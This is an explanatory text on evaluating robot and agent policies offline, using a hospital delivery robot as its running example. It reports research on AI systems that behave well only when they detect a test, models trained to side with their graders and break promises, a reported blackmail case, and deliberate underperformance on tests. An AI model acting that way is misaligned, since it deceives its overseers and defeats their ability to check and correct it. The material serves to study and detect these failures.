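An offline policy can't make these runs in the hospital before its release, so the evaluator needs a substitute for the hospital.

| Test world | What happens after the policy acts | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged scenes | The robot moves, and everyone else repeats their recorded path | Low, if good logs exist | Nobody reacts to the robot |
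| Hand-built simulator | A physics engine computes the result, and programmed people react | Modelling and calibration | Wrong friction, contact, appearance or human reactions |
| Video world model | A neural network generates the next camera images | Large-scale training | Invented objects and successes |

NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, began as a replay of logged traffic. It uses about 120 hours of city driving, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The policy plans the next four seconds, and a simple simulation moves its car along that path while the other vehicles repeat what they did in the log. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the policy plans only once, so the run isn't really closed-loop. A replay would be a poor test of the delivery robot, because a recorded visitor can't step aside. NAVSIM's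 second version adds a stage with artificial images that depend on the policy's first move, and scores from this approach correlate strongly with closed-loop results.

In a hand-built simulator, other road users or visitors can react to the agent. But someone has to model every object, and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports that making the images match reality can take months. The programmed reactions are also guesses. If the modeller programs visitors to move when the robot is still five metres away, the robot will never appear to push anyone aside.

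World models avoid the modelling work, but they tend to predict better outcomes than would really occur. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a clean video of it succeeding. *MiraBench* explains that the model was trained mostly on successes and reverts to the common outcome. The same tendency could hide harm to people. A model trained on footage in which visitors always step aside safely will probably show them doing so however the robot behaves.

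Further training can reduce the optimism. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, and its model generated far fewer false successes on failed grasps. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also learned from failures, and its estimated success rates for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates over 540 trials. In both tests, however, the model received actions that a policy had already chosen. The policy never reacted to the generated images, so its errors and the model's couldn't compound. Such errors accumulate on long tasks, as Deng and colleagues found when they compared world models with RoboFQE.

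A world model can become less optimistic and still be poor at telling good actions from bad ones. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), this happened when every disturbed run was labelled a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model's values for successful and failing actions differed by 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the paper's own method, which uses verified outcomes. An evaluator should therefore check both how often a world model rates known failures as successes and how often it rates known successes as failures.

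### Gemini Robotics policies in generated video

In a Google DeepMind study, Choromanski and colleagues let policies react to generated images. They adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to take a starting image and a planned sequence of robot positions and generate what the robot's four cameras would show. The policy planned its next movements from those images, and the loop continued for eight seconds. People then watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

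One study used a simulator to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and repeated the tests on real robots. The project took more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

The team also edited the starting images to change one thing at a time: the background, a small toy in the scene, a large toy, or the object the robot had to handle. For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object most, and tests in rebuilt real scenes confirmed this order. The ranking error was 0.06. To calculate it, take the largest gap in real success rate between each condition and any condition wrongly ranked against it, then average those gaps across conditions. If the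 simulator swapped two of the four conditions, with real success rates of 70% and 60%, the error would be 0.05. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a familiar banana instead.

The predicted success rates were consistently too low, although such predictions are usually too high. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a world model errs in a particular direction, and shouldn't compare the raw predicted rate with a fixed pass mark. The model also handled small objects poorly and sometimes made new objects appear. Eight seconds would be enough to show the delivery robot approaching a crowd, but not the rest of its round.

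### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A hospital with a fixed limit needs an accurate rate as well as a ranking. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, get one by running the policy in many simulated scenes and in a small number of real ones, each with a simulated twin. In the simplest version of their method, the estimate is

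μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

The first sum averages the results f of N simulations. The second averages the difference between the real result y and the simulated result over n paired scenes. The estimator works like doubly robust estimation, with the simulator in place of the fitted values.

Suppose the delivery robot displaces someone in 45% of 2,000 simulated crowds. The hospital then stages 50 crowds in a closed-off corridor and rebuilds each of them in the simulator:

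| | Displaced someone in simulation | Displaced nobody in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced someone in reality | 22 | 9 |
| Displaced nobody in reality | 1 | 18 |

The robot displaced someone in 31 of the 50 real crowds and in 23 of their simulated versions. The correction is (31 − 23)/50, or 16 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 61%, close to the true 60%.

The 50 real trials alone would have given 62%, so the simulator's benefit is greater precision. It reduces the standard error from 6.9 percentage points to 6.0, which would have taken about 65 real trials without it. Running more simulations would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 50 paired trials. If the simulated and real results had been unrelated, the standard error would have risen to about 10 points, and the hospital would have done better to ignore the simulator.

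Badithela and colleagues found savings of about this size with a robot arm and roughly 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of real trials. For a more general policy with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. When they left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials. The simulator had apparently captured little except that one position was harder than the rest.

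The method's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials, but only if the real scenes are a random sample of the conditions that matter. Staff volunteers who know the robot may move out of its way sooner than visitors would, and the correction would then make the simulator match how staff behave. The method also can't correct the simulator's estimate of how often a rare harm occurs. If the robot knocks someone over once in 1,000 crowds, 50 real trials have a 95% chance of including no falls.

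### Scoring how a car drives

The evaluator also has to decide what to score. NAVSIM's original score, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives it, is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Breaking either rule reduces the whole score to 0. The other terms measure comfort, progress and the time left before a possible collision. More progress can therefore make up for less comfort, but not for causing a collision. A car that makes only 60% of the possible progress but does everything else well scores 0.83.

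An extended version adds rules on traffic lights and driving direction. It doesn't penalise the policy for breaking a rule that the human driver in the recording also broke. This exemption is reasonable when the driver had to swerve round an obstacle, but it would excuse the delivery robot for going through any crowd that an operator had gone through.

Measures of human-likeness have a similar weakness. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) measures similarity by the average distance between the simulated car and the human driver's position at the same moment, but favours a broader score that compares patterns of behaviour. Neither measure can show that the human behaved well, so a delivery robot could match its operators exactly and still go through 10% of crowds, as they do.

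*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) scores a policy against the UK Highway Code, one rule at a time. Each rule gets a score from −1 to +1, averaged only over the video frames in which it applies. Suppose a rule applies in 2% of frames and the car always breaks it. Counting the other frames as compliant would give an average of 98% compliance, while the rule's own score would show that the car never obeys it.

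An overall score can also improve while something important gets worse. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested a way of choosing among a policy's candidate paths in 100 simulated scenes. Average scores and progress rose and the car left the road less often, but collisions became slightly more common. On 280 safety-relevant scenes built from real driving logs, the method raised a different policy's success rate from 29% to 31%, so that policy still failed in most of them.

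### Costs in Safety Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a set of simulated robot tasks that measures harm separately from the reward. A robot might have to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The simulator adds up costs when the robot enters a hazardous area, hits a pillar, or touches or moves a fragile vase. In other tasks, the cost depends on speed. The paper's main comparison sets a limit of 25 on the total cost.

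PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, exceeded the cost limit on all 20 navigation tasks. PPO-Lag adds a penalty for cost and adjusts it during training to keep the total cost under the limit. It stayed under the limit on 14 of the tasks, sometimes by achieving almost nothing. In a task where a small car has to press buttons, PPO-Lag's cost was about half the limit, compared with 16 times the limit for PPO, but its reward was 1% of PPO's. The tradeoff was better on the speed-limited tasks, where PPO-Lag had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less reward.

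These agents learned by trial and error, but an evaluator can run a frozen offline policy on the same tasks. Code assigns the costs, so raters can't disagree about them, but the costs cover only what somebody programmed. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully covered the constraints that arise when robots work with people. To test the delivery robot, the hospital would have to add simulated visitors and a cost for making a visitor step aside.

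### Harm, power and deception in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests agents for conduct that a physics engine can't easily detect. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses between written options. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues) describes three groups of labels. Thirteen labels cover ethical violations such as deception, stealing and killing. Four cover forms of power: physical force, money, social influence and influence on other people's well-being. One, called disutility, covers actions that make other characters worse off.

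Each label answers a question about a scene. The deception label covers whether the player lies, misleads or deceives, including by white lies, according to the extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). The money label covers the economic impact of the player's actions, so honest earnings can raise an agent's power score. An action takes the labels of the scene it leads to, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025).

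Accounts of who wrote the labels differ. Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built the benchmark in 2023, reported labelling it with language models and checking the models against human annotators. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the labels they used as the combined judgements of several experts. When they trained classifiers to predict the labels, they dropped scenes on which crowdworkers had disagreed. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector of misaligned behaviour, concludes that both the annotations and bias from the order of the options limit how well a detector can do on these games. Small differences between agents' scores therefore mean little.

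Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other scores are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 164 | 177 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 107 | 101 | 98 |
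| Language model told to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 108 | 99 | 101 |
| Oracle, which reads the labels | 13.1 | 82 | 34 | 89 | 66 |

The reinforcement learning agent, which trained by playing each game for points, scored by far the highest and did by far the most harm. The ethical instruction barely changed the language model's totals and did not reduce deception. That model was LLaMA 2 7B, from 2023, so its scores are almost no evidence about current models.

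The oracle shows how low a score can realistically go. It avoids one kind of conduct at a time, and its totals are averages over those attempts. In some scenes, every option involves a violation, so no agent can score zero. The reinforcement learning agent's scores also varied widely between games. For killing, the mean was 162 and the standard deviation was 190, so an evaluator should look at each game separately.

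### Designing scenarios

An evaluator who builds new scenes can make them more informative by changing one relevant feature at a time. The hospital could keep the same corridor and crowd and change only how long the crowd takes to clear. The delivery robot would go through 29% of the time when the wait is one minute, 60% when it is two and 95% when it is four. By the hospital's weights, it should wait every time, because displacing someone counts as much as a five-minute delay. The hospital could then fix the wait at two minutes and vary who is in the way. If the robot went through more often when the person used a wheelchair, the wheelchair would be the only possible explanation.

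Other scenes should make the agent's task conflict with a limit on its behavior. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tests language model agents this way with 847 rules drawn from privacy law, the EU's AI Act and security standards. It measures task success and compliance under pressures such as urgency or an appeal to authority. For the delivery robot, the evaluator could add a message that a ward needs blood at once and make the shortest route pass through a crowd of patients on crutches. Running the same scene without the message would show whether urgency changed the robot's choice.

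Choromanski and colleagues generated such conflicts automatically. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to keep only scenes that contained a hazard, left some ambiguity about the safe action, and required both the image and the instruction to resolve it. They excluded plainly dangerous requests because a filter could reject those without running the policy. When told to grab a red block quickly, one policy moved its gripper into a person's hand. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying there. The researchers reproduced both failures with real props, so these weren't errors of the video model. They don't report a failure rate, so the examples show that the policy needs fixing but not how often it would cause harm.

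The evaluator can estimate the rate of a rare failure by making the dangerous condition common in simulation and then correcting for its real frequency. Suppose one crowd in 500 includes someone on crutches, and the robot knocks people over only in those crowds. A thousand ordinary simulated crowds would include about two of them and probably produce no falls. If the evaluator instead simulates 1,000 crowds that all include someone on crutches and sees 30 falls, the estimated overall rate is 3% of 1/500, or 6 falls per 100,000 crowds. Researchers have used this method, which is importance sampling applied to scenes instead of actions, to test self-driving policies. It works only for conditions that the evaluator has thought to include and whose real frequency is known.

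### Noise, and episodes that end early

A policy may also pass in a clean simulator and fail once its sensors and motors are slightly off. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, test for this without looking inside the policy. At each step, they add noise to what the policy observes, let it choose an action, and then disturb the action before the simulator carries it out:

s̃ = f_s(s; σ_s), then ã = f_a(π(s̃); σ_a)

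Here s is the true state, π is the policy, and σ_s and σ_a set the amount of sensor and action noise. The evaluator repeats the test over a grid of values, called the noise envelope, and records where the policy remains acceptable. In tests of one simulated car, evaluators also changed its mass and friction, delayed its actions by up to five steps, and rearranged its surroundings.

Counting safety violations alone would be misleading here, because a policy that stops early has less time to cause harm. For example, a delivery robot that stalls in the first corridor displaces nobody. MACHIAVELLI's totals have the same problem, since they cover a whole game and shorter games contain fewer violations. To avoid this problem, GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total cost exceeds the limit. Their *Unified Reliability Metric* is 1 minus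 the share of episodes that fail.

They applied it to Safety Gymnasium tasks and ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting. The algorithms TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag both penalise cost during training.

| Policy and conditions | Task failures | Safety failures | Combined failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, PPO, no noise | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Car, PPO, sensor noise 0.10 | 80.7% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
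| Car, TRPO-Lag, no noise | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Four-legged robot, TRPO-Lag, no noise | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

When its sensors become unreliable, the PPO car mostly stops completing the task, but counting only safety failures would make it look safer. The TRPO-Lag car shows another advantage of combining task and safety failures in one measure. It would pass a separate 5% limit on each, but the two kinds of failure hardly overlap, so they add up to almost 4.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the combined rate could be as high as 5.1%, so GS and colleagues reject the policy.

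These tests used a lenient safety limit, counting an episode as a failure only if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit TRPO-Lag had trained under. Even so, the policies tolerated very little sensor noise. In a task where a simple robot navigates to goals, TRPO-Lag failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and 3.0% with action noise of 0.10, but in 68% when sensor noise of 0.10 was added. It met the 5% limit on failures only without sensor noise. A hospital should therefore measure the errors of its robot's cameras and distance sensors and include that level of noise in the grid.

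## Why a policy can pass and still be misaligned

Suppose a retrained delivery robot answers every question correctly, keeps to its limits in the simulator and copes with sensor noise. It could still be misaligned. The evaluator may have asked too few questions, or the robot's goal may match the hospital's in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. The robot may also behave well only when something in its surroundings indicates that it is being tested. An evaluator could rule out the last two possibilities by checking every situation the robot might meet, but that can take more computing power than anyone has.

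### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward, and it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

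The delivery robot's training reward left out displaced people, but nothing was wrong with the reward in CoinRun. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward during training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They think it may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can do more to pursue a wrong goal.

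A test score alone may not reveal that a policy has the wrong goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, just by running into it, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. An evaluator therefore needs to know how well a policy with the wrong goal would score on the same test.

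An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't fit the training data perfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

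More varied training helps, but the amount of variety needed depends on the task, and nobody knows it in advance. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But a maze agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

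*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst expected regret, or shortfall from the best achievable return, instead of maximising its average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, but its regret in that level is large. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur under approximate optimisation of the standard objective but not of the regret objective. In simulated grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted misgeneralization better than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods seek out levels that expose a wrong goal, and a learner with a fixed log can't generate such levels.

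### Yellow badges

Suppose the hospital retrains its robot with its own reward, and the new robot waits for every crowd in the log. All the visitors in those crowds wore yellow badges, so the robot may have learned to wait either for people or for yellow badges.

Both rules choose the same action in every logged row, so they have the same importance weights and the same estimated value of −2 per crowd. Held-out rows don't distinguish the rules, because the visitors in them wore yellow badges too. If the hospital switches to blue badges, the robot that follows badges will go through every crowd and fall 3 short of its estimated value each time.

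An agent can plausibly learn a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Their agents learned by trial and error, so the researchers could add new levels and train again, which developers with a fixed log can't do.

The evaluator could find out within minutes whether the robot responds to badge colour by recolouring the badges in some logged images and checking the robot's action probabilities. But the evaluator would first have to suspect the badges. Crowds in the log may also share a time of day, a floor colour and a noise level, and the robot could have learned to respond to any of these.

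Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate this search. Their algorithm compared the training data with images from 50 new levels, without any rewards, and produced two candidate goals that amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person then chose a goal by picking one of two images that illustrated them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42%. The researchers' company owns the algorithm, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The idea would still suit an offline evaluator, because a hospital can film a new ward before any robot enters it.

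### When the log teaches a robot to recognise supervision

People often behave better when someone is watching, and a log of their behaviour will reflect this. Suppose supervisors in red vests were in view at 40% of the logged crowds, and operators went through 1% of the time when a supervisor was there and 16% otherwise, for an average of 10%. Training on the minutes-only reward, with the same α as before, multiplies the odds of going through by about 13.5.

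| | Operators go through | Robot goes through | Robot's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in view | 1% | 12% | 0.36 |
| No supervisor | 16% | 72% | 2.16 |

With ε at 0.5, this robot passes any trial that supervisors in red vests attend but fails on its ordinary rounds. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone or having any concept of a test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a theorem about such cases and calls the problem *normative indistinguishability*. It has three premises:

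1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. A policy can respond to a signal z that carries information about whether a test is under way, such as the red vest.
3. Two policies act identically in all the tested histories but differently in some others.

The conclusion is that no test of behaviour under those conditions can tell the two policies apart. For the proof, write the probability of seeing a particular record during the test as

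P(record) = Σ P(z | test) × Π P(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z)

The sum runs over the possible signals and the product over the steps. The observations oᵢ and the signal come from the test. Only the last factor, the probability of each action aᵢ, depends on the policy, and by the third premise it is the same for both policies. Each possible record is therefore as likely under one policy as under the other, so both pass equally often, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

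The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third premise, which assumes that two policies behave the same during the test and differently outside it. The proof adds that the test can't reveal the difference. The badge-following robot satisfies this premise without recognising any test. The signal makes the problem worse because the evaluator could try every kind of crowd and still learn nothing about unsupervised rounds, as long as a red vest is present each time.

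The theorem doesn't indicate how common such policies are, and it doesn't imply that a policy that passes is deceptive. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests are useful for finding failures and measuring behaviour under the tested conditions.

In a simulated example, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava, and every test layout has blue guardrails. One policy always takes the safe path. A second takes it only when guardrails are present and otherwise tries a shortcut across the lava. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Testing the second policy on these layouts would have given a 96% chance of seeing it fail within five episodes.

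Ordinary training can produce a policy that acts differently in evaluation and deployment, at least when someone sets out to make one. Santos-Grueiro showed this in response to the objection that training favours simple policies and so wouldn't produce one with a hidden condition. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment, and the model did so perfectly on new prompts. The experiment doesn't show that training produces such policies by accident. The behaviour was also fragile. When the instructions conveyed the same thing in different words, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time and no valid label in two thirds of cases.

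### Language models and their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to pursue whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to detect in ordinary tests, because a model that pursues reward and a model that pursues its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

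The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. They used training to instill these beliefs because a model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or take it as a sign of a test. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could break an explicit promise to finish.

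| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its leaders would have broken more promises in the second column. Neither version did, so both sided with the grader, the late one much more strongly. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, though by different amounts.

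These results are about reinforcement learning in general, not just offline training. Unlike o3, an offline agent isn't graded on its own behaviour during training, so it has less opportunity to learn what graders reward. But an agent tuned offline from a language model that was trained like o3 could inherit the habit.

Measuring how often models recognise tests is difficult. In evaluations designed to bring out reasoning about graders, two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so counting mentions would miss some of the behaviour. Models can also recognise that they are being measured. Højmark and colleagues show a hand-picked case in which GPT-5.5 interpreted the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

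Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also considers its methods for measuring this recognition imperfect. The company warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

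Passing a well-known test is weaker evidence of alignment than passing a new one, because the model may already know the test. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs in one simulated company, while several later models never did so in the original evaluation. Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the result.

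### Why not check everything?

If an evaluator could check every possible situation, neither a hidden goal nor a hidden signal would matter. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results that limit this approach:

| What the checker wants to establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A simple property of a network built from a common type of unit (ReLU) | NP-complete |
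| An alignment property of a feed-forward network, for all inputs | NP-hard |
| A strict safety requirement on a sufficiently expressive policy, in certain settings | coNP-complete |
| An alignment property of a system that can run any program, for all inputs | Undecidable |

For an NP-hard problem, no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty with neural networks comes from their ReLU units. Each unit is on when its input is positive and otherwise off, meaning it outputs zero, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. Checking one combination is easy because the network then behaves like a linear formula. But fifty units can have about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 36 years to check at a million a second.

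When checking a policy is coNP-complete, one bad situation proves that the policy is unsafe, and anyone can confirm it quickly, but no short proof that there are no bad situations is known to exist in general. When a problem is undecidable, no program can give the right answer for every system, however long it runs. The undecidability result needn't apply to the delivery robot, because a frozen network with a fixed number of layers and a finite set of possible sensor readings has only finitely many cases. It might apply to an agent with unlimited memory.

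These are all worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, so they don't show that any particular policy is hard to check. Verification programs can often rule out huge groups of combinations at once. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence on this point. The results rule out a procedure that can certify any system under any conditions, but a hospital doesn't need a procedure that general.

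The hospital could make the problem much smaller by limiting the policy's inputs. Suppose a separate vision system passes the policy only five facts: the number of people (1 to 20), the expected wait (1 to 15 minutes), the hour, whether anyone uses crutches or a wheelchair, and whether the delivery is urgent. These facts can combine into 28,800 situations, which a computer could test in half a minute at 1,000 per second. If the policy took raw images instead, even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels would have about 10³⁰ possible versions.

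Checking all 28,800 cases would show what the policy does with each description, but not whether the descriptions are correct. If the vision system counts only people with yellow badges, the old problem recurs in a different component. The hospital would have to test that component separately, though counting people is much easier to score than good behaviour.

### Looking inside, varying the test and claiming less

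Santos-Grueiro's main proposal is to record what happens inside the policy. Two policies that give the same answers may compute them differently, and the theorem doesn't apply if the evaluator can see the difference. The evaluator could look in the robot's network for activity that responds to red vests, suppress it, and see whether the robot starts going through crowds. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are reliable enough to guarantee anything.

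In CoinRun, the agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated values. The value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inspected only the value estimates would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. Offline agents often have separate policies and Q-functions too, so an evaluator should check any conclusion drawn from one against the behaviour of the other.

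Making tests harder to recognise also helps, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a policy's behaviour can then change:

V ≤ √(2 · I)

V is the largest possible difference between test and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. I is the information, measured in nats, that the policy's inputs carry about whether it is in test or deployment. Suppose the best possible guess from a robot's inputs about whether it is in a test or on a real round is right 55% of the time in either case. Then I is about 0.005, and V is at most 10 percentage points. If the guess is right 99% of the time, the formula gives an upper bound above 1, which doesn't limit V because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

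The hospital could roughly estimate this figure by training a classifier to distinguish test images from ordinary ones. A good score would prove that the test is recognisable, but a poor score might only mean that the classifier missed a clue. Ten percentage points is a lot for a harm that should happen once in 1,000 crowds, so the bound is more useful for frequent behaviour, such as going through crowds, than for rare accidents.

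The remaining option is to make a narrower claim. Santos-Grueiro regards test results as valid for the conditions tested, and considers it an error to extend them to all conditions. The hospital could limit the robot to two corridors with familiar lighting and badges, and claim only that it waits for crowds there. Evidence can support that claim, and monitoring after release can show when the conditions no longer hold.

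Großmann doubts that a guarantee is enough in open environments. It depends on a description of the world that may be wrong or go out of date, and even rare failures add up. If a robot failed once in every 10,000 crowds, a fleet that met 50,000 crowds a day would have about five failures a day. This is a good reason to count expected failures across the whole fleet, but a narrow guarantee still has some value.

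### When an assessor relies on limited capabilities

An assessor can sometimes accept a system without knowing whether it is aligned, because the system couldn't do much harm even if it were misaligned. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

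The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm avoids most of the problems with hidden goals and with tests the model can recognise, although a model that deliberately underperforms could undermine the argument. The argument also stops holding as capabilities grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's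 early warning threshold.

The hospital could similarly argue that its robot is too light and slow to injure anyone badly, whatever goal it has learned. That wouldn't show that the robot treats visitors considerately, since a slow robot can still make people step aside. The hospital would also have to reconsider the argument if it raised the robot's speed limit, even with the same policy.

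## Correcting a policy that fails, without new interaction

If a hospital's robot fails a check, the hospital still has the log and can ask people for new judgements about old recordings. The log and these judgements are often enough to train a better policy without running the robot again, but the correction has to suit the fault. The delivery robot's reward counts only minutes, so optimising it more thoroughly would send the robot through even more crowds.

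### Bad examples in the data

Suppose the engineers drop the minutes-only reward and clone the operators' behavior instead. The cloned policy goes through 10% of crowds. Under the visitors' weight of −9, it falls short by 0.7 per crowd, which is more than the ε of 0.5, so it fails. The fault is now in the operators' examples, and people can mark the bad ones.

Feedback Manipulation Regularization (FMR), from Poole and Lee, adds such marks to any imitation method. A person watches replays and labels actions good or bad, and each label gives every available action a temperature τ:

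- After a bad label, the action taken gets τ = β and the others get 1.
- After a good label, the action taken gets 1 and the others get β.
- Without a label, every action gets 1.

Training then adds a term to the imitation loss:

loss = imitation loss + c · average over rows of Σ π(a|s) · ln τ(s, a)

In most of the experiments β was 10 and the strength c was 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the term penalises only the probability that the policy gives to discouraged actions.

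With two actions, let p be the clone's probability of going through and 1 − p its probability of waiting. Its imitation loss, −0.9 ln(1 − p) − 0.1 ln p, is lowest at p = 10%. If people label every logged pass-through bad and every wait good, going through has a temperature of 10 in every row, and the new term adds 2.3p. The loss is then lowest at p = 3.1%, which reduces the visitors' shortfall to 0.22, and the clone passes the check. If people label only the pass-throughs, the term acts on a tenth of the rows and adds 0.23p. The clone still goes through 8.3% of the time and fails with a shortfall of 0.58.

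In Poole and Lee's navigation task, people steered a simulated agent to a goal, either through the middle of the room or along its walls. Poole and Lee measured departures from the route using hazards that the agent couldn't observe. The data included 50 good demonstrations of each route and 50 recordings in which people circled the goal without reaching it. A human evaluator labelled the circling recordings. For three locomotion tasks with speed limits, trained programs replaced the human demonstrators, and code labelled speeding as bad.

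FMR worked best with ReCOIL, an imitation method designed for demonstrations of mixed quality. Poole and Lee report that this combination cut misalignment by up to 92% on the middle route and 67% on the wall route, although their tabulated averages give about 89% and 69%. The largest reduction, 98%, was for a simulated swimmer. That result is weak evidence of how FMR would perform with human feedback, because the same count of speeding steps was used to generate the labels and score the test.

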